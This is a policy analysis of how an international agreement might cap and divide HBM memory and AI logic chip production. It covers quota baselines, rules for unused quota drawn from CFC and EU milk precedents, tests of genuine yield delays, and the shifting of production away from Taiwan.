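A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers. Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni gave that ratio in August 2026 and said the gap was widening with each generation, according to Tom's Hardware. HBM is fast because many parts of each die work at once. An HBM4 die has 256 memory sections, called banks, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die. The wiring, power supply and vertical connections for those banks take a lot of space.

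Sreeramaneni also said memory accounts for about 90 percent of the silicon in a package with two processors. A quota that counted every wafer alike would therefore mostly count memory.

HBM uses wafers that could otherwise make ordinary memory. A Samsung executive said in September that HBM takes about 20 percent of the industry's DRAM wafers and will take nearly 30 percent in 2027, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. If a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary memory, 20 percent of the wafers produces only about 8 percent of the bits.

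A ceiling on HBM would therefore help buyers of ordinary memory. If the total number of wafers stayed the same, holding HBM to 20 percent of them instead of 30 would leave 14 percent more for everything else. PC and server makers would welcome the extra supply, because the contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026).

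### How the base quarter changes each firm's quota

Suppose the ceiling is 100 million stacks a year, so each percentage point of market share equals a million stacks. The figure is invented but realistic. TrendForce once forecast shipments of more than 30 billion gigabits for 2026, which would be about 104 million 12-layer stacks (I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*).

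The first five rows of the table use revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The last two rows use estimates by the investment bank Bernstein and a forecast by UBS. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports both. Bernstein's estimates cover only the two Korean firms, so Micron's share is assumed to have stayed at 18 percent.

| Basis for the quota | SK Hynix, millions of stacks | Samsung | Micron |
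|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q2 2025 | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Revenue, Q3 2025 | 56 | 23 | 21 |
| Revenue, Q4 2025 | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Revenue, Q1 2026 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Revenue, Q2 2026 | 50 | 33 | 18 |
| Revenue, Q3 2026 (Bernstein) | 38 | 44 | 18 |
| Bits, 2027 (UBS forecast) | 39 | 41 | 20, with any others |

Samsung's quota would more than double if the base were the second quarter of 2026 instead of the second quarter of 2025, while Micron's would barely change. Averaging the four quarters to mid-2026 would give SK Hynix about 55 million stacks, Samsung 25 million and Micron 20 million.

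Even a past quarter may not provide an agreed baseline. Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue rose 33 percent in the third quarter, to $8.7 billion, and SK Hynix's rose 11 percent, to $7.6 billion. Those growth rates imply that the two firms were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint Research had SK Hynix ahead by 17 points. On Bernstein's figures, Samsung's quota for that quarter would be about 40 million stacks instead of 33 million. Bernstein made its estimate indirectly, from the export statistics of the Korean provinces where each firm makes or packages HBM. Counterpoint Research has also revised its own figures for the third quarter of 2025. It first put SK Hynix at 57 percent and Samsung at 22 percent, as LaPedus reported in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, and later moved one point from SK Hynix to Samsung. Inspectors would need the firms' own production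 records.

Revenue is a poor basis for a quota in stacks when firms sell different generations. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between SK Hynix's shares of shipments and revenue was small. It had 62 percent of shipments, according to SK Hynix, and 64 percent of revenue. The gap is probably larger now. In September 2026, Samsung's HBM exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung was selling more competitive HBM4. A revenue baseline would probably give Samsung more stacks than it had made, although the ratio doesn't mean that its prices were four times as high.

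Separate quotas for each generation would produce larger swings. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 still came from HBM3E. UBS had predicted that SK Hynix would supply about 70 percent of the HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2026. After SK Hynix's delay, a baseline of HBM4 shipments in the first half of the year would have favoured Samsung and Micron, whose shipments for Rubin began in March, according to S&P Global (2026). By the time SK Hynix caught up, the quota would have gone to its competitors. A single quota for all generations seems fairer, as long as it counts bits or stacks rather than sales.

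### Two ceilings on one chip

If an agreement limits both logic chips and memory stacks, the scarcer one determines how many AI chips anyone can finish:

finished AI chips = the smaller of L and M / s

If governments allow 1,000 logic chips and 6,000 memory stacks in a year, and each chip needs 8 stacks, there is enough memory for 6,000 / 8 = 750 finished chips. The other 250 logic chips have to wait for the next year's memory. If governments raised the logic ceiling to 2,000 without allowing more memory, output would still be 750.

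The lower ceiling also affects who earns the quota rent. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, memory makers could charge up to $750 more for each of the eight stacks. Foundries would earn nothing extra from the logic ceiling, because their quota would cover more chips than the available memory could supply. Samsung's additional 18 million stacks from the later base quarter could then be worth $13.5 billion a year in rent.

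A new chip design can change how many chips can be made, even if the ceilings stay the same. According to a table in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), a typical processor used four stacks with HBM2, five with HBM3 and eight with HBM3E. If the next design needed 12 stacks, 6,000 stacks would be enough for only 500 chips.

The effect also depends on how the agreement counts memory. A 16-layer HBM4 stack holds 48 gigabytes, a third more than a 12-layer stack. If the ceiling counts stacks, designers can switch to taller ones and still get 750 chips, each with more memory. If it counts gigabytes, an allowance of 216,000 gigabytes covers 6,000 of the shorter stacks, enough for 750 chips, but only 562 chips with the taller stacks. Counting gigabytes would keep total memory fixed, but makers would still have a reason to make the memory faster.

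Designers could respond by putting six stacks of memory on each chip instead of eight. They could then finish all 1,000 chips, and total computing power would rise by a third if each processor stayed the same. Those chips would be better suited to training than to running large models. Designers could also use ordinary memory such as LPDDR, the kind found in phones. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC's partner Cadence has shown example designs for AI chips that use it. A memory ceiling therefore limits computing power less tightly than a logic ceiling does.

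### Memory alone, logic alone, or both

Both ceilings are practical because production is concentrated in a few firms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. HBM scored 4,174, based on shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. The shares for the second quarter of 2026 would give about 3,900. Advanced packaging is more concentrated, at 8,100, and so is leading-edge logic, most of which TSMC makes.

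| | Memory only | Logic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | TSMC, with Samsung, Intel and SMIC far behind | All of them |
| Counting | Stacks are easy to recognise, but vary in size and speed | Inspectors must separate AI chips from phone chips | Each count helps to check the other |
| Other use for the lines | Ordinary memory | Phone and PC processors | Both |
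| Main gap | Chips with fewer stacks or ordinary memory | Stockpiles of HBM | Two sets of quotas to negotiate |

Memory makers could adapt to a ceiling quickly. When qualification delayed SK Hynix's HBM4 in 2026, the company moved some of its capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, according to TrendForce. At present prices, it might not even lose money on the switch. According to Counterpoint Research figures cited by TechRadar, DRAM sells for about $2 a gigabit and HBM4 is heading toward $4. A wafer holds three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, so it could bring in $6 from ordinary memory for every $4 from HBM, before the cost of stacking the HBM. HBM would have to sell for more than three times as much per bit to earn more from a wafer. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a surge in HBM prices in 2027, so this comparison may not last.

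If companies can easily stop making HBM, they can also start again. About four-fifths of the industry's DRAM wafers go to other memory products, and a country that left the agreement could order its firms to convert some of the lines that make them to HBM. The firms would still need machines to make the vertical connections and stack the dies, so inspectors should count those machines as well as the finished stacks.

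*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, argues that governments could halt chip production if necessary, partly because so few companies make HBM. A halt would not require yearly memory quotas. The best arrangement is probably to let the logic ceiling set the number of AI chips and require memory makers to report every stack. If fabs made 1,000 logic chips for packages that each hold eight stacks, and memory makers shipped 9,000 stacks, inspectors would know to look for the 1,000 extra stacks. A separate memory ceiling makes more sense if governments doubt that they can count logic chips reliably.

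### What the three makers and their governments would want

| Company | Where it makes memory wafers | Where it stacks them |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | South Korea; Indiana planned from 2028 |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | South Chungcheong province, South Korea |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan; Idaho planned from 2027 | Taiwan; Singapore planned from 2027 |

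**SK Hynix** would want a baseline from 2025, or an average that includes that year. It also depends more on HBM than its competitors do. In the third quarter of 2025, HBM made up about 20 percent of its DRAM shipments but 40 percent of its DRAM revenue, according to The Asia Business Daily. In 2026, HBM prices fell and ordinary memory became more expensive, according to Counterpoint Research (cited in TechRadar and in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026)). This held back SK Hynix's growth. A tight ceiling that raised HBM prices could therefore suit the company if it kept most of the quota.

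**Samsung** would want the latest possible baseline, or one based on planned output, since it aims to double its HBM shipments in 2027. Counterpoint Research's MS Hwang expects it to have the largest share of the HBM market that year, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Samsung could also argue that all DRAM should count because its other lines could make HBM. Its share of DRAM revenue was 38 percent in the third quarter of 2026, against 29 percent for SK Hynix and 21 percent for Micron (The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026)). If the three divided the HBM ceiling in those proportions, Samsung would get 43 million stacks, SK Hynix 33 million and Micron 24 million.

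Micron would gain most from quota credit for unfinished plants. As of December 2025, it planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho fab in mid-2027, open a second fab there by the end of 2028, and begin supplying memory from New York in 2030. The United States would probably support such credit. Under a host-territory rule it would have almost no HBM quota today, because Micron's present output would count mainly against the quotas of Japan and Taiwan.

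South Korea's position would be much stronger under a memory ceiling than under a logic ceiling. Its two companies had 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but Samsung's Korean fabs made only 5 percent of the sample industry's logic output. South Korea could use a large memory quota to bargain for more logic, while Taiwan would worry that South Korea could leave TSMC's chips without memory.

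### Samsung as memory maker and foundry

Samsung is the only company that makes both HBM and leading-edge logic chips for other companies. Suppose it has 5 percent of the 1,000 logic chips and 33 percent of the 6,000 stacks in the earlier example. It can finish all 50 of its logic chips with 400 of its 1,980 stacks. That leaves 5,600 stacks from all three makers for the other 950 logic chips, enough for only 700 of them, or 74 percent. Samsung could therefore guarantee chip designers that a logic order will come with memory, which TSMC could not do.

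This could help Samsung win foundry customers that its manufacturing process alone would not attract. It might be good for competition with TSMC, but designers that stayed with TSMC could run short of memory. The agreement could require Samsung to sell most of its stacks to all buyers on the same terms, whoever makes their processors.

Samsung's base dies cause a smaller problem. If the logic quota counted every wafer at 5 nanometres and below, Samsung's 4-nanometre base dies would use up quota, while SK Hynix's 12-nanometre ones from TSMC would not. The quota should therefore exclude base dies. Inspectors could still count them to check memory output, because each stack needs exactly one. TSMC's records could show the most HBM4 stacks SK Hynix could have built. This check is weaker for Samsung, which keeps the records for both its base dies and its finished stacks.

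### Why the firms could not divide the ceiling themselves

Three companies that know one another's business well could probably agree on shares faster than governments could. But competitors that agree among themselves to limit output would ordinarily break American, European and South Korean competition law. Several memory makers fixed DRAM prices between about 1999 and 2002. Samsung later paid a criminal fine of $300 million in the United States, and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, paid $185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined the cartel's other members a total of €331 million.

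A government order protects companies more than a private agreement does, though courts may still examine it. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. A jury found against them in 2013, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of deference to Chinese law. Japan's car makers had clearer protection, because in 1981 the American attorney general assured Japan in writing that companies following its trade ministry's export limits would not violate American antitrust law.

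*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that countries give production quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". An alliance run by companies would need a legal exemption in every major market. It would be safer for governments to set the memory quotas and order the firms to follow them, with written assurances from competition authorities. Each firm should report its output and plans only to the inspectors. The order should not cover prices or the choice of customers, which the three companies would still have to decide separately.

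## What happens to quota that a producer cannot fill

A producer may not manage to make all the chips its quota allows. A new process usually starts with a low yield, which engineers raise over a year or more by finding one source of defects after another. Machines can also arrive late, customers can cancel and memory can run short. In most years at least one producer will probably fall short of its quota, usually one with a new fab.

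Even experienced companies miss their dates, sometimes by years:

| Process | Early plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 10 nm | Processors in 2016 | Volume shipments from mid-2019 |
| Intel, 7 nm (later renamed Intel 4) | First products in 2021 | First processors on sale in December 2023 |
| Samsung, 3 nm | Volume production in late 2021 | Initial production in June 2022 |

Intel blamed low yields when it postponed its 10-nanometre process again in April 2018. It sold a few 10-nanometre laptop processors that year, with their graphics circuits switched off. A rule that tested only whether production had started would have counted the process as working a year before it was profitable for Intel. In July 2020 Intel said the yield of its next process was about twelve months behind target. It then had TSMC make the main processors for the data-centre chip that was meant to be the first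 product of that process. Samsung was only about half a year late with its 3-nanometre process, but Korean newspapers blamed poor yields when its Exynos 2500 processor was left out of the Galaxy S25 phones of early 2025.

### Five rules for 60 unused units

Suppose the sample industry's cap is 1,000 units and the quotas follow each producer's plans: 720 for TSMC, 80 for Samsung, 50 for Intel, 120 for SMIC and 30 for Rapidus. Intel makes 20 units and Rapidus none, while the others fill their quotas. The agreement needs a rule for the 60 units of unfilled quota.

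| Rule for unused quota | World output | Effect on honest forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| It expires | 940 | Little reward for an early warning |
| The holder saves it | 940 now, more than 1,000 later | A shortfall costs nothing, so neither does an inflated plan |
| The holder lends or sells it | Up to 1,000 | Early notice earns money, but so does quota for a fab that may never work |
| The authority reassigns it within the year | Up to 1,000 | Holders hide shortfalls if they fear losing next year's quota |
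| The holder loses it for good after repeated non-use | 940 at first, then up to 1,000 | Strong reason to exaggerate and to run wafers for show |

**Expiry** is the simplest rule and the safest for the cap. Its main weakness is that governments might start to count on some quota lapsing when they set the cap. If they wanted 1,000 chips' worth of output and expected 6 percent of quota to lapse, they might set the cap at 1,064. Output would then exceed 1,000 in the first year that every fab filled its quota.

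**Reassignment** would mostly help TSMC. If the authority divided the 60 units in proportion to the quotas of the three producers that could use them, TSMC would receive about 47, SMIC 8 and Samsung 5. Intel and Rapidus received 80 units between them, and TSMC, the largest incumbent, would get back more than half of that amount. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, with 8,000 chips to a unit, TSMC's 47 units would be worth about $2.3 billion.

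The authority could offer the units to smaller producers first, in which case Samsung would get 24 and SMIC 36. The US government might well object. The authority could instead charge for reassigned quota. At $5,000 a chip, TSMC would keep only about $380 million of the rent and would have less reason to hope that Rapidus fails.

Reassignment also has to happen early. Because an AI chip takes months to make, TSMC could do little with quota it received in October unless it had already started the wafers. It might start them before it had the quota, betting that Rapidus would fall short. If Rapidus filled its own quota, TSMC would have chips without quota and would press the authority to let it sell them.

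**Saving** lets small yearly shortfalls accumulate. If Intel and Rapidus each saved 30 units a year for five years, they would hold 300 between them. With the capacities invented earlier, 150 units for Intel and 30 for Rapidus, they could make only 100 units more than their quotas in the sixth year. But if they could sell their saved quota to TSMC, world output could reach 1,300 in a single year. TSMC would need to make 1,020 units, and its invented capacity is 1,500.

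Total output over the six years would still be within the combined caps, but that would not prevent a sudden build-up. If the quota counted chips, one made five years late could be about ten times as powerful as the one it replaced. A government planning to leave the agreement could also save quota and release it just before giving notice. Limiting carryover to 10 percent, as was done for textiles, and making it expire after one year would reduce the amount that Intel and Rapidus could carry forward to 8 units.

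**Lending or selling** its quota would let Rapidus earn up to $1.4 billion a year from its 30 units without making a chip. The money could help pay for the fab, but it would also reward governments for inflating their plans. Lending for a year at a time is somewhat better than a permanent sale, because Rapidus would still have quota when its process worked. The authority could also deduct some quota with each transfer. American rules for HFC refrigerants, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Transfers of allowances*, deduct an extra 5 percent from the seller, so a company that sold 20 units of allowances would give up 21.

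**Forfeiture** stops a producer from holding unused quota indefinitely, but it can be wasteful because a producer may make chips at a loss to keep its quota. The European Union's milk rules let governments take back unused quota from a farmer who sold less than 70 percent of it in a year. At that threshold, Intel would have to make 35 units to protect its quota of 50. If it lost $5,000 on each additional chip (an invented figure), making the 15 units it lacks would cost it $600 million. The 30 units of quota it would otherwise forfeit would be worth $1.4 billion a year once it could fill them.

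A producer could keep quota it can't fill much more cheaply if inspectors counted wafers instead of working chips. Rapidus would need to show output of 21 units, or 168,000 chips. If inspectors credited it with 29 chips a wafer, as in the earlier Fab A example, it could start 5,800 wafers and throw them all away. That would cost about $41 million a year, at the running cost of $7,000 a wafer assumed earlier. Airlines face a similar choice because they can lose airport slots they don't use. In December 2021 Lufthansa's chief executive said the group would make 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots.

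### British CFC quota in a Greek factory

The Montreal Protocol lets countries transfer production rights to one another. Under paragraph 5 of UNEP's *Article 2*, a country may give another any part of its production limit for one or more years, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits. They don't need anyone's approval, but both must notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms and the period by the time of the transfer.

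The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains the purpose of quota transfers. As the limits fell, individual plants would produce too little to run economically, so a transfer could keep one plant busy while another closed. The same reasoning applies to chip fabs.

Greece used quota from the United Kingdom under the rule to produce CFCs for developing countries in 2004 and 2005. The figures in the table come from UNEP's *Decision XVIII/25* and *Decision XIX/21*. They are in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

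| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece's own limit | 1,168 | 730 |
| Quota from the United Kingdom | 1,786 | 1,374 |
| Combined limit | 2,954 | 2,104 |
| Greek production | 2,793 | 2,142 |
| Difference from combined limit | 161 below | 38 above |

Greece failed to notify the secretariat in advance in either year, and the other parties found it in breach both times. They also found it had exceeded its production limit in 2005. Greece blamed the 38 tonnes on a misunderstanding of its baseline and on errors in its 1995 data. A treaty committee refused to change the baseline because Greece could not verify the new figures. The parties warned Greece but imposed no penalty. Greece had already stopped making CFCs in January 2006.

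The transfers allowed Greece to produce more than twice its own limit, while total production exceeded the combined limit by less than 2 percent. Late notice of transfers did little harm with CFCs, but if a transfer of chip quota were reported late, the chips could already be running in a data centre by the time inspectors learned of it. An authority for chips should therefore approve each transfer before the fab starts the wafers.

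A transfer can also raise world output without breaking any limit. If Britain would have left the quota unused, Greek production under it was additional. American regulations dealt with this in an unusually strict way, set out in eCFR's *Availability of production allowances in addition to baseline production allowances*. When an American company acquired production rights from another country, that country had to lower its own limit to the smallest of three amounts:

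- its limit under the treaty, minus the transfer;
- its limit under its own law, minus the transfer;
- its average production over the previous three years, minus the transfer.

Suppose Intel had a quota of 50 units, had averaged 20 a year and sold 15 units of its quota. The first two amounts would each be 35 and the third would be 5, so Intel could make only 5 units. Together with the buyer's 15, that equals the 20 Intel had been making. Rapidus, with no past production, could sell nothing. Producers therefore can't profit from fabs that exist only on paper, but lending also can't put otherwise unused quota to use. The United States ended most such trades in 1996, so there is little experience with the formula.

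A country with no production limit can't easily take part in transfers. In UNEP's *Transfer of Production Rights under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993), the secretariat concluded that developing countries could not receive production rights before 1999, because no production limits applied to them until then. Countries whose limits began later under a chip agreement would be in the same position.

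### Unused milk quota in the European Union

From 1984 to 2015, each country in the European Community, and later the Union, had a milk quota, which national authorities divided among farmers. If the country exceeded its total, the farmers responsible paid a levy, but the government could first cover some of their excess with quota that other farmers had left unused. According to European Commission slides, governments could share out the unused quota in proportion, use other objective criteria, or not reassign it at all.

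Suppose one farmer produces 20 tonnes over her quota and another leaves 15 tonnes of his unused. At the levy rate in force in the system's last years, the first farmer would owe about €5,600 on her 20 tonnes. If the unused quota were reassigned to her, she would owe the levy on only 5 tonnes, or about €1,400.

Irish farmers called reassigned milk quota "flexi-milk". Dairies that had exceeded their quotas in 1985–86 had about 26 million gallons to distribute, with priority for four categories of farmers, according to *Milk Production* (Oireachtas, 1986), from the records of Ireland's parliament. The government published estimates during the year so that farmers could see whether the country was likely to exceed its limit. Production still sometimes exceeded the limit, and Oireachtas (2004) reports a levy of €9.57 million.

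Nobody knew how much flexi-milk, the unused milk quota available to farmers who had exceeded theirs, there would be until the year was over. The Irish Examiner's *Farmers demand fleximilk figures in bid to reclaim €10m in quota fines* describes dairies withholding up to €20 million from farmers' payments to cover a levy later estimated at about €10 million. Farmers could not get the difference back until the government released the final figures.

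In Germany, some politicians thought reassignment encouraged farmers to gamble. A German rule of 2004, quoted in a legal opinion on BAILII, let a dairy pass unused quota to suppliers who had delivered too much. A proposal from the same year, available from the legal site umwelt-online, would have limited this to 5 percent of a farmer's own quota to make overproduction riskier. Germany introduced a limit of 10 percent in 2006–07, but a 2008 motion in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, called it insufficient and proposed suspending reassignment by dairies to curb "speculative" deliveries. These documents are evidence of what politicians believed, and those politicians wanted higher milk prices, so they don't establish how many farmers were gambling. But reassignment did give farmers an incentive to overproduce, and it would give TSMC the same incentive.

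Under the EU's milk quotas, unused quota generally stayed within its own country. In 2006–07 farmers in seven countries owed €221 million in levies for exceeding their quotas, while France left 636,000 tonnes unused and the United Kingdom 479,000, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Levies for milk quota overruns total 221 million*. At that year's rate of about €285 a tonne, the levy corresponds to an excess of some 775,000 tonnes, which the unused French and British quota alone could have covered. An Irish minister told parliament that governments had discussed a Union-wide flexi-milk system, which would have applied as long as total production stayed within quota (Oireachtas, 2011), but they did not adopt it.

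In the last year of EU milk quotas, twelve countries exceeded their limits by 2.9 million tonnes and owed about €818 million in levies, according to The Cattle Site's *Last EU Milk Quotas Exceeded by Over Two Million Tonnes* (2015). Farmers knew the quotas would end on 31 March 2015, so many had good reason to enlarge their herds early and accept the levy. A chip agreement that settled accounts only after the year ended would encourage the same behaviour. Producers should have to obtain reassigned quota before they start any wafers beyond their own limits.

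### Testing whether a delay is genuine

To avoid punishing Rapidus for honest technical trouble, the authority would have to distinguish it from a company that is holding quota without trying to use it, or running wafers for show. Sales figures can't do this, because all three would have few chips to sell. Fab records would show more:

| | Wafers and machines | Defects | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
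| Genuine delay | Machines installed; regular test wafers | High but falling | Few pass the electrical test |
| Quota held without a serious project | Few machines or wafers | No steady measurements | None |
| Wafers run to protect quota | Wafer starts just above the required minimum | No improvement | Scrapped or unsold |

Defects per square centimetre is the most useful measure of a fab's progress, because a fab can improve a lot before it has much to sell. Intel said in September 2024 that its 18A process was below 0.4. At 0.4, by the simple yield formula, about two-thirds of laptop chips of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 4 percent of H100-sized AI chips would. A fab can therefore be in commercial production and still be unable to fill a quota for large AI chips.

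Inspectors could measure defects with a standard test chip made mostly of SRAM cells, which Rapidus has been struggling to produce. A few dozen wafers a month would be enough, so nobody would gain by running thousands. The inspectors should take the first measurement themselves, since a company could otherwise exaggerate its early defects to show improvement later.

A workable test might have these conditions, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

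1. Before the year starts, the producer files a forecast of its output and defect level.
2. By the end of June, it returns any quota it doesn't expect to fill.
3. Its machines are in place or on order, with deposits paid.
4. Its defect level falls by at least a quarter during the year.

A producer that met all four would get its full quota back the next year, and the authority would lend the returned units to others in the meantime. This would give Rapidus a reason to admit in June that it can't fill its quota, while TSMC still has time to use it. A producer that kept its quota past June and then missed its forecast by more than, say, 10 percent would lose the unused part for the following year as well.

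A producer could lose its quota permanently after failing to fill it two years in a row. New Zealand Legislation's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) lets the regulator revoke an HFC importer's eligibility after two years without use, but the regulator must weigh several factors first. Under the milk rules, farmers who lost their quota because they had stopped producing could recover some or all of it if they resumed within about two years. A similar provision would help a fab that lost its quota shortly before its process began to work.

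The test would not help a producer whose process works but whose customers have gone elsewhere. Intel, for example, could have few defects but idle production lines. It should also return the quota it cannot fill, and after two or three such years there would be little reason to keep reserving that quota for it.

### Who sees the yield data

Companies guard yield figures closely because customers and rivals can use them to work out costs. If a wafer costs $20,000 to make (an invented figure), each working chip costs about $690 when the wafer yields 29 of them and about $1,540 when it yields 13. A customer who knew the yield could bargain much harder, and a competitor would know how far it had to cut its price to win the order.

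Inspectors would need monthly counts of wafers started and scrapped, the number of chips that pass the electrical test, the defect measurements and a log of major machine failures, but not the process recipes. Rivals would need to know only the total quota available for reassignment. But with so few producers, TSMC could infer almost exactly what had happened at Rapidus from a return of 30 units in June. Investors would notice as well. Intel's shares fell by about 16 percent the day after it announced its 7-nanometre delay in 2020, so a company might rather lose some quota than admit a problem early.

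The authority could reduce this problem by combining all returns into one figure and publishing it once, at the end of June. SMIC would also worry that American officials could learn from detailed defect records which missing machines hurt it most, and so which exports to restrict next. It might accept a joint team that examined the records inside the fab and sent out only the chip counts and a pass or fail result. Japan would then have to take a failing result for Rapidus on trust, unless the agreement let an appeal panel examine the same records on site.

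## Using quotas to move production away from Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips used for AI, so a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake there could stop most of the world's supply. Governments could reduce that risk by setting Taiwan's quota below its current share of production and letting fabs elsewhere make the rest of the capped output.

### The case for moving production, and Taiwan's answer

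In the sample industry, whose outputs are invented, Taiwan makes 800 of the 1,000 units. If its fabs stopped for a year, the rest of the world would have 200 units, or 400 if Taiwan had been making only 600. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, made the same argument in early 2026, according to Asia Financial's *Taiwan Says it Won't Move 40% Chipmaking or Advanced Tech to US*: "You can't have all semiconductor manufacturing 80 miles from China."

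A cap makes such a stoppage somewhat less damaging, because chips already in data centres keep working and most of them are not from the latest year. Suppose the world has made 1,000 units a year for five years and each chip lasts five years, so 5,000 units are in use. Losing a year of Taiwan's output would reduce that number by 16 percent if Taiwan makes 800 units a year, and by 12 percent if it makes 600. In a fast-growing industry, most of the chips in use are new, so losing a year's output hurts far more.

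Moving fabs would also leave other weak points in place. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65 percent of the world market. Chinese companies supply nearly all gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Fabs also need helium wherever they are located. Qatar, which produces about a third of the world's helium, had to halt production in 2026 because of the war in Iran, according to the Stimson Center.

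Many people in Taiwan believe the concentration of fabs there protects the island, and call it the "silicon shield." They expect that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needs, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend it. If half the fabs moved, China might hesitate less and the United States might have less reason to defend Taiwan.

The Chinese half of this argument is weaker than it used to be, because American rules now keep most Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips made in Taiwan. The American half still has some force. The Stimson Center says that Washington's pressure to move production has made Taiwanese people trust the United States less. But it expects the United States to depend on Taiwan for most of its supply for years, and thinks that joint investment could give Americans a larger stake in the island's safety.

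Lutnick has argued that moving production would make Taiwan safer. In September 2025 he said that producing half the chips in the United States would give Americans "the capacity to do what we need to do" in a crisis, according to TRT World's *Taiwan 'will not agree' to produce half of its semiconductors in US*. Either theory is hard to test, since nobody can observe a war that chips prevented. A modest shift would probably not remove the shield, because no other country could replace 600 units within a few years, but a move to 200 units might remove it.

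### What a fixed total changes

Without a cap, TSMC can reduce Taiwan's share of its production while making more chips there, and its current construction follows this pattern. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company had nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in progress, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

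A cap removes that option unless it grows. The table shows how much Taiwan could make at its present share and at 60 percent:

| Cap | Taiwan at 80% | Taiwan at 60% | Everyone else at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| 1,333 | 1,067 | 800 | 533 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 |

With a cap of 1,000 units and a 60 percent share, Taiwan would have to give up 200 of the 800 units it makes today. At the invented rent of $6,000 a chip, those 200 units are worth $9.6 billion a year. If the cap doubled and Taiwan kept the same share, it could make 1,200 units, 50 percent more than today.

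The cap would have to grow by a third before Taiwan's share could fall to 60 percent without a cut to its quota. If all the growth went to other countries, that would take about six years at 5 percent a year and more than fourteen at 2 percent.

A low cap would make the shift easier to carry out but harder for Taiwan to accept. Fabs outside Taiwan made 200 units last year, so they could fill 40 percent of a 500-unit cap without installing new machines. Taiwan's output would fall from 800 units to 300, whereas equal percentage cuts would leave it at 400.

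### The 50-50 split and the 40 percent aim

The American government has asked for several different shares of chip production. In his September 2025 interview with NewsNation, Lutnick said he had told Taiwan that "it's vital for you to have us produce 50 percent". Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief tariff negotiator, answered on 1 October that her team had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not.

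In January 2026 Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. A few weeks later he described his goal as "40% market share in leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing". Cheng rejected the move in a television interview reported on 8 February: "I told the US side very clearly — that's impossible." She said that Taiwan had built its chip industry over several decades and could expand in the United States but not redistribute its existing capacity. In July President Trump predicted that the United States would have 40 to 60 percent of chipmaking by the end of his term, according to TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026).

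Meeting these goals would move very different amounts of production. The next table applies them to the sample industry with a cap of 1,000. It assumes that American buyers take 700 units and that every unit the United States gains comes from Taiwan.

| Goal | United States makes | Taiwan makes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 800 |
| 40% of American demand | 280 | 590 |
| 50% of American demand | 350 | 520 |
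| 40% of Taiwan's production moves | 390 | 480 |
| 40% of world output | 400 | 470 |
| Half of Taiwan's production moves | 470 | 400 |

Lutnick's NewsNation remarks fit both 50 percent rows, since he spoke of making half of Taiwan's chips in the United States and also of chips "for American consumption". The two readings differ by 120 units. Without a cap, negotiators can leave this ambiguous because TSMC can build in both places, but an agreement that divides 1,000 units would have to specify which reading applies.

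### The trade deal of January 2026

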